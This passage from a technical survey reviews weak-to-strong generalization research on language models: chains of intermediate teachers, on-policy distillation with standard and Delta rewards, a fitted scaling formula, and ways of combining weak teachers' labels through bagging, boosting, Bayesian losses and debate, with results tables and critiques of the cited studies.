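| Mixed answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The chain taught style well, but its students scored much lower on content. Results also depended on the weak teacher. Content ratings were 5.3 on TruthfulQA and 7.0 on AlpacaEval with Gemma as the teacher, and 2.9 and 3.2 with Falcon. Somerstep and colleagues concluded that the chain offers some protection against losing accuracy but still lets the weak model damage the strong one too much.

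Refinement avoids much of this damage because the strong model writes the training answers itself. It uses the weak answers to work out which style to adopt, and can draw on its own knowledge for the facts. In a chain, GPT-3.5-Turbo learns facts as well as style from the weak model, and GPT-4o-mini can then learn the weak model's factual mistakes from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The researchers also propose a stricter test than beating the weak teacher. To pass, a student must outperform the same strong model without any weak training. The chain probably fails this test on content. In the main pirate experiments, its content ratings were well below those of refinement, which were close to or above those of the original strong model.

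*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) found that, in a mathematical model, neither refinement nor training on weak labels met all the paper's requirements for successful weak-to-strong generalization. One requirement is that the student's predictions approach the correct answers as the amount of data grows. Training on weak labels fails this requirement because the teacher's systematic errors remain. Every step of a chain involves training on weak labels, so using more examples at each step would not by itself remove these errors.

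## When a higher-scoring intermediate model teaches worse

The chains described so far passed on labels or written answers. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, built chains in which the teacher instead scores the student's own writing token by token. On mathematics problems, none of their eight chains beat training the final student directly from the smallest model, even though the intermediate models were more accurate than the smallest one.

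### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Usually the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation the student does the writing, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer, one token at a time.
2. The teacher processes the same question and answer. At each position, it computes the probability that it would have written the student's token.
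3. Each token receives a reward: log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely. The student then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

For example, if the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gave it 60%, the reward is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If the student gave it 60% and the teacher 10%, the reward is about −1.8.

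The procedure needs questions but no correct answers, because the reward depends only on the two models' probabilities. The expected reward is at most zero, and it equals zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A perfectly trained student would therefore copy its teacher, as it would with unlimited weak labels.

According to *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training on the teacher's answers minimizes the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher writes. On-policy distillation minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the teacher gives a low probability to something the student writes. A student trained this way can therefore keep its own way of solving a problem if the teacher also gives it a reasonable probability.

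The choice between training on a teacher's written answers and on-policy distillation matters most when the teacher is much weaker than the student. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) taught a 14B model, Bao and colleagues found that training on the teacher's written answers scored 28.4 percentage points below on-policy distillation. When teacher and student were the same size, the difference was less than one point. A single pass of training on the small teacher's answers lowered the 14B model's starting score by 32 points. On-policy distillation afterwards did not make up the loss, and the student peaked 19.4 points lower than it did without that pass.

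### The design

The experiment used Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. All five first went through general training in following instructions. The questions, about 14,800 for training and 6,300 for testing, came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

For the chains, the researchers applied reinforcement learning only to the 0.5B model. It wrote several answers to each question, a program checked the final results, and training made the successful answers more likely. The resulting "expert" scored 39.8% on the test. It then taught a larger model by on-policy distillation, and the best version of that model taught a still larger one, and so on. Some chains passed through every size up to 14B, while others skipped sizes, such as 0.5B to 1.5B to 7B.

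Five chains used the standard reward. Three used a variant that Bao and colleagues call Delta, which compares the teacher with its own earlier state:

Delta reward = log(teacher's probability after its training) − log(teacher's probability before it)

This reward favours tokens that the teacher's training made more likely, regardless of how likely the teacher is to produce them overall. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point.

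For comparison, the researchers distilled the 0.5B expert directly into each larger model. They also applied reinforcement learning directly to each larger model, which serves as the ceiling because it trains the full-size student using correct answers.

Each reported score is the highest the student reached during training. Finding that peak and choosing the best version of each intermediate model both require correct answers. The teacher's reward can't replace them, because it kept rising in runs where accuracy had begun to fall. A rough alternative is to track how far the student has moved from its starting point, measured by the square root of the average KL divergence per token. At first, accuracy rose almost linearly with this distance, typically up to about 0.3. However, only 9 of the 25 standard runs clearly departed from this linear trend during training, so it is a loose guide to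 when to stop.

### The chains against direct distillation

The table gives peak accuracy in percent. The Delta chain figures come from the chain that passed through every size.

| Student | Standard, direct | Standard, chain | Delta, direct | Delta, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4 | 60.4 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 7B | 72.7 | 70.0–71.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| 14B | 77.7 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Every chain scored below direct distillation, and longer chains scored slightly below shorter ones. Reinforcement learning on the student itself beat them all, reaching 73.6% at 3B, for example.

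The margins are small, and each configuration had only one training run. With 6,300 test questions, random variation in the answers alone gives the difference between two scores near 60% a standard error of up to about 0.9 points. The researchers also tested the chain models less often during training than the directly trained ones, so the chain models' peak scores had fewer chances to be high by luck. This slightly favours direct distillation in the comparison.

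All the chains fell short of the direct runs, which is some evidence that the shortfall is real. But they all started from the same 0.5B expert, and there was only one direct run for each combination of size and reward. The results are therefore stronger evidence that chains didn't help here than that they did harm.

Changing the reward had a larger effect than adding steps. Direct distillation with the Delta reward beat standard direct distillation by 2.2 to 3.9 points at these three sizes, without training any intermediate models.

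Beating the teacher is an especially easy test in this experiment because both students already outscored it before distillation. The expert scored 39.8%, while the 3B student started at about 53% and the 14B student at about 73%. Distillation from the expert raised the 3B student's score by about 8 points and the 14B student's by about 5.

### A teacher's score and its teaching value

After learning from the 0.5B expert, the 1.5B model scored 53.0%, 13.2 points more than the expert. But the 3B student taught by the 1.5B model scored 60.4%, while the one taught directly by the expert scored 61.4%. Even if the one-point difference is noise, the higher-scoring teacher did not produce a better student.

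When Bao and colleagues instead trained a 1.5B model by reinforcement learning, it scored 63.6% and raised a 3B student's score by 17.6 points, about twice the gain from the 0.5B expert. The chain's 1.5B model was the same size and started from the same point but had learned from a weaker source, so its size was not the obstacle.

To describe how teaching value depends on score and size, the researchers fitted a formula to the peak scores under the standard reward:

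1 − G_peak = 0.97 × N_S^−0.30 × N_T^0.27 × (1 − G_T)^0.95

G_peak is the student's peak accuracy and G_T is the teacher's accuracy, both as fractions. The formula relates the student's error rate at that peak to the teacher's error rate. N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's sizes in billions of parameters. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula uses the student's size for both, because larger teachers brought little further benefit.

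The exponent of 0.95 means that the student's error rate is nearly proportional to the teacher's. The positive exponent on N_T means that of two teachers with the same score, the larger one produces the worse student. For the 3B student, the two cases work out as follows:

- **Direct, from the 0.5B expert (39.8%).** The error is 0.97 × 3^−0.30 × 0.5^0.27 × 0.602^0.95, or about 0.36, so the formula gives an accuracy of about 64%.
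- **Chain, from the 1.5B model (53.0%).** The error is 0.97 × 3^−0.30 × 1.5^0.27 × 0.470^0.95, or about 0.38, so the formula gives an accuracy of about 62%.

The intermediate teacher's higher score cuts the student's predicted error by 21%, but its being three times as large raises that error by 35%, so the student ends up slightly worse. By this formula, the 1.5B model would need to score about 56% to teach as well as the 0.5B expert.

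The predicted order is right, but both predictions are too high, since the observed scores were 61.4% and 60.4%. When the researchers refitted the formula without the runs at one model size and used it to predict those runs' scores, the typical error was 1.7 points. That is larger than the difference between chain and direct training at 3B or 14B.

The formula does not independently confirm the chain result either, because it was fitted partly to the chain runs. Those runs were needed to separate the effect of a teacher's size from that of its score. Among teachers fully trained by reinforcement learning, larger models always scored higher, whereas the chains supplied teachers with low scores for their size.

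### A test outside the fitted data

Bao and colleagues therefore tested the formula on a teacher they had not used to fit it. They took a 3B model early in its reinforcement learning, after 58 of 580 training steps, when it scored 66.0%, slightly higher than the fully trained 1.5B model's 63.6%. Each model then taught a 7B student.

The formula predicted that the 3B teacher's student would peak at 74.1%. It peaked at 73.8%, below the 77.5% reached by the 1.5B teacher's student. A formula based only on the teacher's score and the student's size predicted 76.3% for the 3B teacher's student, and one based only on the two sizes predicted 79.5%. Both wrongly predicted that the 3B teacher would produce the better student. The two students differed by 3.7 points, much more than the differences in the chain experiment, but this result also rests on single runs.

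However, the larger teacher in this test was also less fully trained. The same is true of the chain's 1.5B model, so the formula's penalty for size may be a penalty for having learned little since general training. The table compares the teachers' approximate scores before their mathematics training with their scores after it.

| Teacher | Score before | Score after | Student | Student's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
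| 0.5B expert | 15% | 39.8% | 3B | 61.4% |
| 1.5B from the chain | 40% | 53.0% | 3B | 60.4% |
| 1.5B, fully trained | 40% | 63.6% | 7B | 77.5% |
| 3B, early version | 53% | 66.0% | 7B | 73.8% |
| 3B, fully trained | 53% | 73.6% | 7B | 80.3% |

In both surprising cases, the better teacher had gained about 24 points from its training and the worse one about 13. The gain can't be the only factor, since the fully trained 3B model had gained slightly less than the fully trained 1.5B model and still taught better. As with chains of labels, it would help to compare equally accurate teachers. For example, a 1.5B model whose reinforcement learning stops at 53% accuracy could teach the 3B student. If that student also did no better than the expert's student, the problem would be incomplete training rather than the chain itself.

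### Why the intermediate model may teach worse

Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it offers the student new capabilities. Much of the 1.5B model's score comes from pretraining and general training, and a 3B model already has most of that knowledge. The 1.5B model's skill at solving these problems came from the 0.5B expert, which could teach the 3B model directly.

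This explanation draws on *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which compared teachers that differed in training. A 7B teacher from the same training pipeline as its 1.5B student improved the student only a little, while a version of that teacher with further reinforcement learning improved it much more. In another experiment, the student was a 1.5B model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The 7B teacher scored slightly higher than this student, but distillation made the student worse. The student fell to about the same level as when it was taught by its own version from before reinforcement learning.

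A teacher can have the "new capability" without being able to answer the training questions. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), distillation from a teacher that had received further reinforcement learning worked even on questions the teacher never solved. A teacher trained with the same recipe as the student brought little improvement, even on questions it always solved. The teacher's token probabilities evidently contain useful information that its accuracy does not measure.

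*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports a related pattern in code and mathematics. With larger teachers, students stopped improving early, while still far behind their teachers. They improved for longer when the teacher was a copy of the student given further reinforcement learning. One of the larger teachers had also been trained this way, so a teacher's new skills may not be enough to help the student if the two models differ too much in other ways.

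Bao and colleagues also suggest that a chain may lose useful habits at each stage. The 1.5B model may pick up only some of the expert's habits, and the 3B model can then learn only those. They base this on *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), which found that smaller models tend to lose what they learn about rare tasks because updates from common tasks overwrite it. That work did not test distillation chains, and Bao and colleagues recorded only overall scores, so their data can't show which kinds of problem-solving a chain fails to pass on.

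The early 3B teacher is some evidence that narrowing isn't the whole explanation. It was trained with reinforcement learning, with no earlier model in between, and still taught worse than its score suggested. The first explanation fits this case better, because the early version had little new to teach.

### Other studies of weak teachers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a weak teacher's training can be more useful than its finished behaviour, but it reports worse results from standard on-policy distillation. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, every student with a smaller teacher scored higher than that teacher after distillation. Feng, Gao and colleagues used a 1.5B teacher that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Standard distillation lowered their 7B student's score from 56.7% to about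 50%, just below the teacher's score. With a reward like Delta, the same teacher raised the student's score to 63.1%.

Differences between the students may explain part of the disagreement. This 7B student had already learned long-form reasoning from a much stronger model, so imitating a small one could harm it more. The choice of measure may also matter, because Bao and colleagues report peak performance, and the students of their smallest teacher declined most clearly after the peak.

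*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* falls between these results. Standard distillation from a 4B teacher, which averaged 48.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, raised an 8B student from 17.0% to 46.5%. The student reached 51.8% when the distillation target instead combined its own starting probabilities with the change in the teacher's probabilities during reinforcement learning. Even replacing that change with the difference between a 4B and a 0.6B model, neither specially trained in mathematics, raised the student from 17.0% to 23.0%, although both models scored below the student's starting score.

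Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) also found in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that standard distillation levels off near the weak teacher's score. Their method trains the student by reinforcement learning and uses the teacher's change only to strengthen certain updates. The student reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone, then surpassed the teacher. But the method needs a program that can check the student's answers, so it can't be used when nobody can tell which answers are correct.

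The studies also differ on whether a weak teacher can beat applying reinforcement learning directly to the student. Bao and colleagues found that it could not, but Feng and colleagues got better results by training a 1.5B model and transferring the resulting change to a 7B model than by training the 7B model directly for the same number of steps. Training for 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the small model, compared with 320 hours for the large one, and the transfer added about 4 hours on 8 processors. Because the comparison used equal numbers of steps, it does not show which method would do better if direct training continued longer.

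These comparisons support using a Delta-style reward. Because each one involves a single step from a teacher to a student, they neither confirm nor contradict the result on chains of increasing size.

### Why the chess result can still hold

The failure of these chains need not contradict the success of chains on chess puzzles, because the experiments differed. In chess, each student learned one move per puzzle from its teacher's labels, and each step used new puzzles. In mathematics, each student wrote whole solutions and received a score for every token, and all stages drew on the same set of training questions.

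The baseline trend also differed. In chess, direct training from the smallest teachers had a PGR close to zero, so a chain had a lot of room to improve on it. In the mathematics experiment, direct distillation from the 0.5B expert gave a PGR of about 55% for the 1.5B student, 64% for the 3B student and 80% for the 14B student, with reinforcement learning on each student as the ceiling. Part of this rise reflects the larger students' higher starting scores. Still, PGR did not collapse as the gap between teacher and student widened, so small steps had no clear advantage.

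In the chain's second step, the 3B student recovered about 36% of the gap between teacher and ceiling when trained by the chain's 1.5B model, compared with roughly 70% when trained by the fully trained 1.5B model. A baseline measured with fully trained teachers can therefore overstate what the later steps of a chain will recover. Before building a longer chain, it is safer to train one intermediate model, use it to teach the next size up, and compare the result with direct training from the original teacher.

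## Combining several weak teachers into one set of labels

An ensemble merges the answers of several weak teachers with the aim of improving the labels, whereas a chain narrows the gap in capability between each teacher and its student.

### Why a vote can beat its voters

Suppose three teachers are each right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which is 78.4% of the time. With five such teachers, it would be right 83.7% of the time.

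If the three teachers are each 70% accurate and all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also 70% accurate. The vote can even be less accurate than the individual teachers. If exactly two teachers are wrong on every question that any of them gets wrong, the majority is wrong on 45% of the questions, while each teacher is wrong on only 30%.

The errors of real teachers fall somewhere between independent and identical. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five small models from different families to judge answers to science exam questions from the SciQ dataset. The models were right on 68.5% to 73.1% of the test examples, and any two of them agreed on about 75%, compared with about 59% if their errors were independent. At 75% agreement, two models are both wrong on about 16% of the examples, twice the 8%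 expected with independent errors. The researchers took the 75% agreement as a sign that the models complement each other. A vote can correct some of their mistakes, but far fewer than if the errors were independent.

An experiment with an ensemble has five steps:

1. Fine-tune several weak teachers on correct labels, in a way that makes their mistakes differ.
2. Have every teacher label the same new examples.
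3. Merge the labels by counting votes (hard voting) or by averaging the teachers' probabilities (soft voting).
4. Fine-tune the student on the merged labels, and a second copy of it on the labels of the best single teacher.
5. Score the ensemble and both students on the same correctly labelled test set.

The ensemble is now the weak teacher, so the PGR formula should use its accuracy. Using a single member's accuracy would credit the student with gains that came from the vote.

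### Bagging and boosting

Bagging and boosting are two long-established ways to get different mistakes out of one kind of model.

In bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", each teacher trains separately on its own random sample of the labelled data. This bootstrap sample is as large as the original dataset, but some of the original examples appear several times and about 37% are missing. The teachers therefore fit different chance patterns in the data, and an equal vote averages these out.

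In boosting, the teachers train one after another. After each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the examples that the latest teacher got wrong, so the next teacher concentrates on them. The teachers then take a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version for yes-or-no questions, weights each vote as follows:

vote = ½ × log((1 − e) / e)

Here e is the teacher's error rate on the reweighted examples. A teacher with an error of 30% gets a vote of 0.42, and one with an error of 50%, no better than guessing, gets 0.

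### A first test on science questions

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches on SciQ. They used GPT-2 small and medium as teachers and GPT-2 medium, large and XL as students.

The bagging experiments compared several ways of making the teachers differ, including sampling the training data and training classifiers on different hidden layers of one model. Each layer represents the question somewhat differently. Ensembles of more than five teachers generally beat a single teacher, and the benefit levelled off beyond about ten. Larger training samples improved accuracy up to 7,000 of the 10,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy stopped rising and sometimes fell slightly, probably because the teachers had become too similar. Bootstrap sampling worked best of the data-sampling schemes.

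The boosting experiments used three teachers trained with AdaBoost and three trained with gradient boosting, which fits each new teacher to the ensemble's remaining error. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with a single teacher and then with the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Teacher | Medium student | Large student | XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, 17 small models | 66.1 → 68.9 | 65.9 → 67.8 | 67.6 → 68.8 | 68.2 → 68.2 |
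| Bagging, 7 medium models | 69.4 → 71.4 | – | 71.7 → 72.7 | 73.0 → 73.8 |
| Bagging, 13 layers of a medium model | 69.4 → 71.9 | – | 71.7 → 72.1 | 73.0 → 73.1 |
| AdaBoost, 3 small models | 68.5 → 68.6 | 67.2 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 67.5 | 68.5 → 67.6 |
| Gradient boosting, 3 small models | 68.5 → 69.5 | 67.2 → 67.2 | 68.0 → 68.8 | 68.5 → 67.9 |

Bagging improved the teachers by 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points and the students by 0 to 1.9. The layer-based ensemble was the most accurate teacher, but its students gained less than those of the seven separately trained models. Sang and colleagues suspect that the bootstrap samples made the teachers' errors more varied.

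An ensemble of seventeen small teachers scored 68.9%, higher than any of their students. Anyone who had built it could have used its answers without training a student.

Boosting improved the teachers only slightly and did not consistently improve the students, because the later teachers were too weak. With AdaBoost, the first teacher scored 68.5%, the second 63.8% and the third 52%, which is close to guessing. The later teachers' training loss barely fell because the reweighted data consisted largely of examples that a small model could not learn.

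The gains in the table are also small compared with the noise. With 2,000 test examples, the standard error of each score is about one point. The single small teacher scored 66.1% in the bagging experiment and 68.5% in the boosting experiment, a difference almost as large as the gain from bagging. The 17 bagged teachers beat the higher of these two scores by 0.4 points.

In a separate experiment, Sang and colleagues improved the labels much more by having a stronger model help the teacher. The teacher, a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, stood in for a human, and an untrained 7-billion-parameter model wrote background information for each question. This raised label accuracy from 67.6% to 74.9% and the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter student from 82.6% to 84.8%. Repeating the labelling 11 times and merging the results raised these figures to 76.8% and 85.1%.

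### Boosting one token at a time

AdaBoost expects one answer per example, but a language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens and chooses each from a vocabulary of thousands. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted boosting to this case by treating every token as an example of its own. They train the teachers as follows:

1. Give every token in the correct answers the same weight.
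2. Measure e_pre, the share of these tokens that the weak pretrained model gets wrong before any fine-tuning. At each position, the model receives the question and the correct tokens so far and predicts the next one.
3. Draw tokens at random in proportion to their weights, with repetition, and put them back into the answers they came from. Fine-tune a new teacher on these answers, but mask the tokens that were not in the draw. The teacher still reads the masked tokens as context, but they do not count in the training loss.
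4. Measure the teacher's error e, which is the total weight of the tokens it gets wrong. If e is at least as large as e_pre, stop.
5. Calculate the weight of the teacher's vote: α = log((1 − e)/e) + log(e_pre/(1 − e_pre)).
6. Multiply the weight of each token the teacher got wrong by exp(α), rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 3.

Masking lets the method train on individual tokens at almost no extra cost, because the model still processes each answer in one pass.

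For example, if the pretrained model gets 60% of the tokens wrong and the new teacher gets 50% wrong, then α = log(0.5/0.5) + log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A teacher with 40% error would get 0.81, about twice the weight. At 60% error α would be zero, and above that it would be negative, so each teacher must beat the pretrained model. AdaBoost's usual limit of 50% error would be too strict, because a model that picks the right token half the time from thousands of options has learned a great deal.

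The formula also makes each teacher less likely to repeat the mistakes of the one before. In the example, exp(α) is 1.5, so the share of the total weight on tokens the teacher got wrong rises from 50% to 60%. After reweighting, this share always equals e_pre. A new teacher that made the same mistakes as its predecessor would therefore have an error of e_pre and fail the test in step 4.

An earlier extension of AdaBoost to many classes adds log(c − 1) to each teacher's vote, where c is the number of classes. With a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens, this adds about 8.3, so teachers with errors of 50% and 40% would get votes of 8.3 and 8.7. Differences in the teachers' accuracy would barely affect their votes, so Agrawal and colleagues introduced e_pre to avoid this.

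The results for one model family, Pythia, do not quite fit this account. The α values listed for it are between about 8.7 and 11.7, which under the new formula would require a pretrained model that gets more than 99.9% of tokens wrong. Those runs may have used the older term, which would give the votes nearly equal weight.

### Merging the teachers' answers

The teachers jointly generate one answer to each new question. At each position, every teacher computes a probability for each possible next token. The method multiplies each teacher's probabilities by that teacher's α, adds the results for each token, and divides by the sum of the α values. It then samples the next token from these merged probabilities. For example, if one of two teachers has α = 0.41 and gives a token a probability of 70%, and the other has α = 0.81 and gives it 20%, the merged probability is (0.41 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.2)/1.22,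 or about 37%.

All the teachers then continue from the chosen token, so they produce one shared answer. For multiple-choice questions, the method picks the option that best matches this merged answer. Mixing probabilities this way requires the teachers to share a vocabulary, as copies of one model do.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the ensemble's error on its training tokens shrinks exponentially as long as every teacher beats e_pre. Each round multiplies the upper limit on this error by:

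(e/e_pre)^e_pre × ((1 − e)/(1 − e_pre))^(1 − e_pre)

In the example, this factor is about 0.98. After five rounds, the most the researchers tried, the proof guarantees only that the error is at most 90%. The proof also assumes that tokens are independent, which is not true of words in a sentence. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

### Results with Qwen models

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters as teachers and one with 7 billion as the student. The questions came from three multiple-choice datasets: ARC (school science), Quartz (how one quantity affects another) and Math-mc (mathematics).

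The researchers divided each dataset in two ways. In the random split, the teachers trained on one half and labelled the other. In the easy-hard split, they trained on easy questions and labelled hard ones. Math-mc comes with difficulty ratings, but the researchers had to estimate difficulty for ARC and Quartz. They repeatedly trained a small model on part of the data and recorded which of the remaining questions it got wrong. They also took models trained on the easy half of Math-mc and tested them on mathematics questions from another benchmark, MMLU.

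The table gives accuracy in percent for the 3-billion-parameter teacher and its student, first with one teacher and then with the ensemble.

| Test | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random split | 54.0 → 57.0 | 56.7 → 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Quartz, random split | 81.3 → 85.2 | 85.0 → 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Math-mc, random split | 61.7 → 64.0 | 62.9 → 65.0 | 65.9 |
| ARC, easy-hard split | 43.0 → 45.8 | 45.4 → 46.7 | 51.2 |
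| Quartz, easy-hard split | 81.0 → 82.0 | 83.3 → 85.7 | 87.5 |
| MMLU, elementary | 71.4 → 73.3 | 73.9 → 76.2 | 75.7 |
| MMLU, high school | 50.0 → 53.0 | 52.6 → 53.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU, college | 33.0 → 37.0 | 46.0 → 47.0 | 47.5 |

On random splits, the teachers gained up to 4 points and the students up to 3.2. On harder questions from the same datasets, the students gained up to 2.4 points. On MMLU, the students gained up to 2.3 points and the teachers up to 6. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the largest gain, on high-school questions.

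The table leaves out the easy-hard split of Math-mc because the published figures conflict. The main results show a student gain of 3.88 points, while the text gives 1.17, which is the remaining distance to the ceiling. The teacher's scores for this test are also identical to those for college mathematics, and a second table gives a very different score for the same single teacher.

Unlike in the standard experiment, the students also trained on the correctly labelled half of the data. A student trained on that half alone scored 56.0% on ARC, 83.5% on Quartz and 62.9% on Math-mc. Adding one teacher's labels for the other half improved these scores by at most 1.5 points, and did not improve the Math-mc score at all. Adding the ensemble's labels instead improved them by 2.1 to 4.6 points.

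The weighted vote also seems to matter. Five 3-billion-parameter teachers with equal votes scored 76.0% on the random split of Quartz, while one teacher alone scored 81.3%. But the equal vote always used all five teachers, whereas the main method used a labelled validation set to choose how many to include, up to five. Some of the main method's advantage may therefore come from leaving out poor late teachers.

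### Results on SciQ

Agrawal and colleagues also used ordinary AdaBoost on SciQ, with teachers from the GPT-2 family and students from GPT-2-medium up to a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. Student accuracy improved by an average of 6.5% on random splits and 3% on easy-hard splits, with a maximum improvement of 14%. PGR exceeded 100% when GPT-2-medium taught GPT-2-large on a random split, but these models are adjacent in size, and PGR is unreliable when the gap between teacher and student is small.

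On the easy-hard split, boosting made the smallest teacher, GPT-2, more accurate but did not help students of GPT-2-XL size or larger. Better labels were evidently not enough when the teacher was so much weaker than the student.

These results are much better than those of Sang and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit with the same algorithm, dataset and model family. Their third teacher's accuracy was close to chance. Small differences in how the teachers train may therefore determine whether boosting works, so it is worth checking each new teacher's accuracy before adding it to the vote.

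### Teachers from different model families

Sang and colleagues suggested that variety could also come from models of similar size but different architecture. Cui and colleagues used five such models as teachers, each with roughly a billion parameters: GPT2-Large, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama. The student was Qwen-7B.

The simplest way to use such teachers is to average the student's loss over their labels. For the usual training loss, this is the same as training on the average of the labels, so a 60–40 split among the teachers has the same effect as a single teacher that is 60% confident.

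Cui and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method that also takes account of how much evidence there is. The student outputs an amount of evidence for each answer instead of a single probability. Amounts of 8 for "correct" and 2 for "incorrect" imply a probability of 80%, and so do 80 and 20, but the second pair expresses much more certainty. The loss has two parts:

- The first part depends only on the implied probability. If a teacher's label is "correct", it is log(10) − log(8), or 0.22, for the amounts 8 and 2, and it is the same for 80 and 20.
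- The second part penalises evidence for the answer that the label contradicts. It is small when this evidence is 2 and larger when it is 20.

The student can collect a lot of evidence for an answer without penalty when all the teachers agree on it. If the teachers disagree, any confident prediction conflicts with at least one teacher's label, so the student learns to stay uncertain.

The researchers tested this with and without the auxiliary confidence loss, which increases a student's confidence in its own predictions. The table gives student accuracy on SciQ in percent, averaged over three runs. The ceiling was 89.8%.

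| Labels | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single teacher | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Three teachers, averaged | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Three teachers, Bayesian | 81.9 | 85.0 |
| Five teachers, averaged | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| Five teachers, Bayesian | 83.1 | 86.6 |

Without the confidence loss, none of the researchers' methods for combining five teachers did better than the best teacher alone. With it, the Bayesian method beat the best single teacher by 2.3 points and simple averaging by 1.3. On a second dataset, CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension, the student trained with three teachers and the Bayesian method scored 76.0%, compared with 73.1% for the best single teacher's student. Without the confidence loss, the Bayesian student again lost its advantage, scoring 69.4%.

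Cui and colleagues report an average PGR of 0.83 for the five teachers on SciQ, but they calculated it against each teacher separately. They did not measure the accuracy of the combined labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better labels and how much from a loss function that is more robust to bad ones.

### One bad teacher in written answers

Written answers are harder to combine, particularly when the models divide words into tokens differently. Cui and colleagues used whole words as the common unit. If a teacher writes a word as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the word has a probability of 0.72. The method then assigns probabilities to the student's tokens for that word so that they also multiply to 0.72.

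The task was slot filling, in which the model reads a request to a home assistant and extracts details such as the time of a meeting. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for near matches. The teachers scored between 0.651 and 0.680, and the ceiling for the student, Llama-2-7B, was 0.748. The best student trained with a single teacher scored 0.702. Simple averaging over five teachers gave 0.716 and the Bayesian method gave 0.721, a difference well within the variation between runs.

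In a third method, joint decoding, every teacher proposed five answers. All the teachers then scored every proposal, and the answer with the best total score became the label. The student scored 0.703 with three teachers and 0.711 with four. Adding TinyLlama as a fifth teacher lowered the student's score to 0.671, but the student scored 0.706 when TinyLlama could propose answers but not score them.

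TinyLlama's score of 0.676 was the second best among the teachers, so its accuracy alone did not show that it would harm the ensemble. It did harm because it judged other models' answers poorly, and joint decoding used those judgements to choose the single answer the student saw. Averaging was safer because the student also saw the other four teachers' labels. Testing an ensemble with each member left out in turn would identify a teacher like this.

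### Specialised teachers

A majority vote counts every teacher equally on every question, which wastes expertise if the teachers know different subjects. Suppose three teachers each specialise in a different subject, with 90% accuracy in their own and 60% in the other two. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 79% of the time. Sending each question to its specialist would raise that to 90%.

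Co-supervised learning, which Liu and Alahi proposed in 2024, follows this second idea. It replaces a single generalist teacher with several specialised weak ones. Agrawal and colleagues describe it as an adaptation of the hierarchical mixture of experts, a design that divides a task among specialised models. It is hard to tell which teacher to trust on a given question without knowing the answer, and if the choice is wrong, there are no other votes to correct it.

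### Debate and ensembles

An ensemble can also help weak teachers use a stronger model's arguments. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a strong model debate the answer to each question and gave the arguments to a weak model as extra context while it trained on correct labels. The arguments were long, and hard for a single weak model to use well, so they combined several weak models, which gave more reliable labels. They report that students trained on these labels did better on the language tasks from the OpenAI paper.

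Debate had the opposite effect for Sang and colleagues. After three rounds, label accuracy was 66.7%, slightly below the weak model's 67.6% without debate. Their weak model had not been trained to judge arguments, and after a debate it sometimes got questions wrong that it could answer correctly alone. In the later work, the weak model's training input included the arguments, which may explain the better result.

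Weak models can also be combined by having them debate one another. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with a plain vote among the same small models, although it did not train a student on their answers. In teams of mixed ability, debate was 1.04 points worse than voting for groups of three and 2.16 points worse for pairs. Giving more accurate models a larger vote widened the gap to 1.35 and 3.40 points, respectively. Debate beat voting only in teams made up entirely of the stronger models, by 0.44 points. Voting is therefore the sensible method to try first with a set of weak teachers.

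### Do the teachers gain more than the student?

In most of these experiments, combining teachers improved the labels more than it improved the student. This was true of all seven bagging comparisons by Sang and colleagues, and of six of the eight Qwen comparisons in the table above. One likely reason is that the student already corrects some of the mistakes that combining teachers removes. Errors that vary from one teacher to another resemble random label errors, and a student with only one teacher can already ignore many of those. Errors that all the teachers share remain after the vote, and are also the easiest for the student to learn. The ceiling also leaves the student less room to improve.

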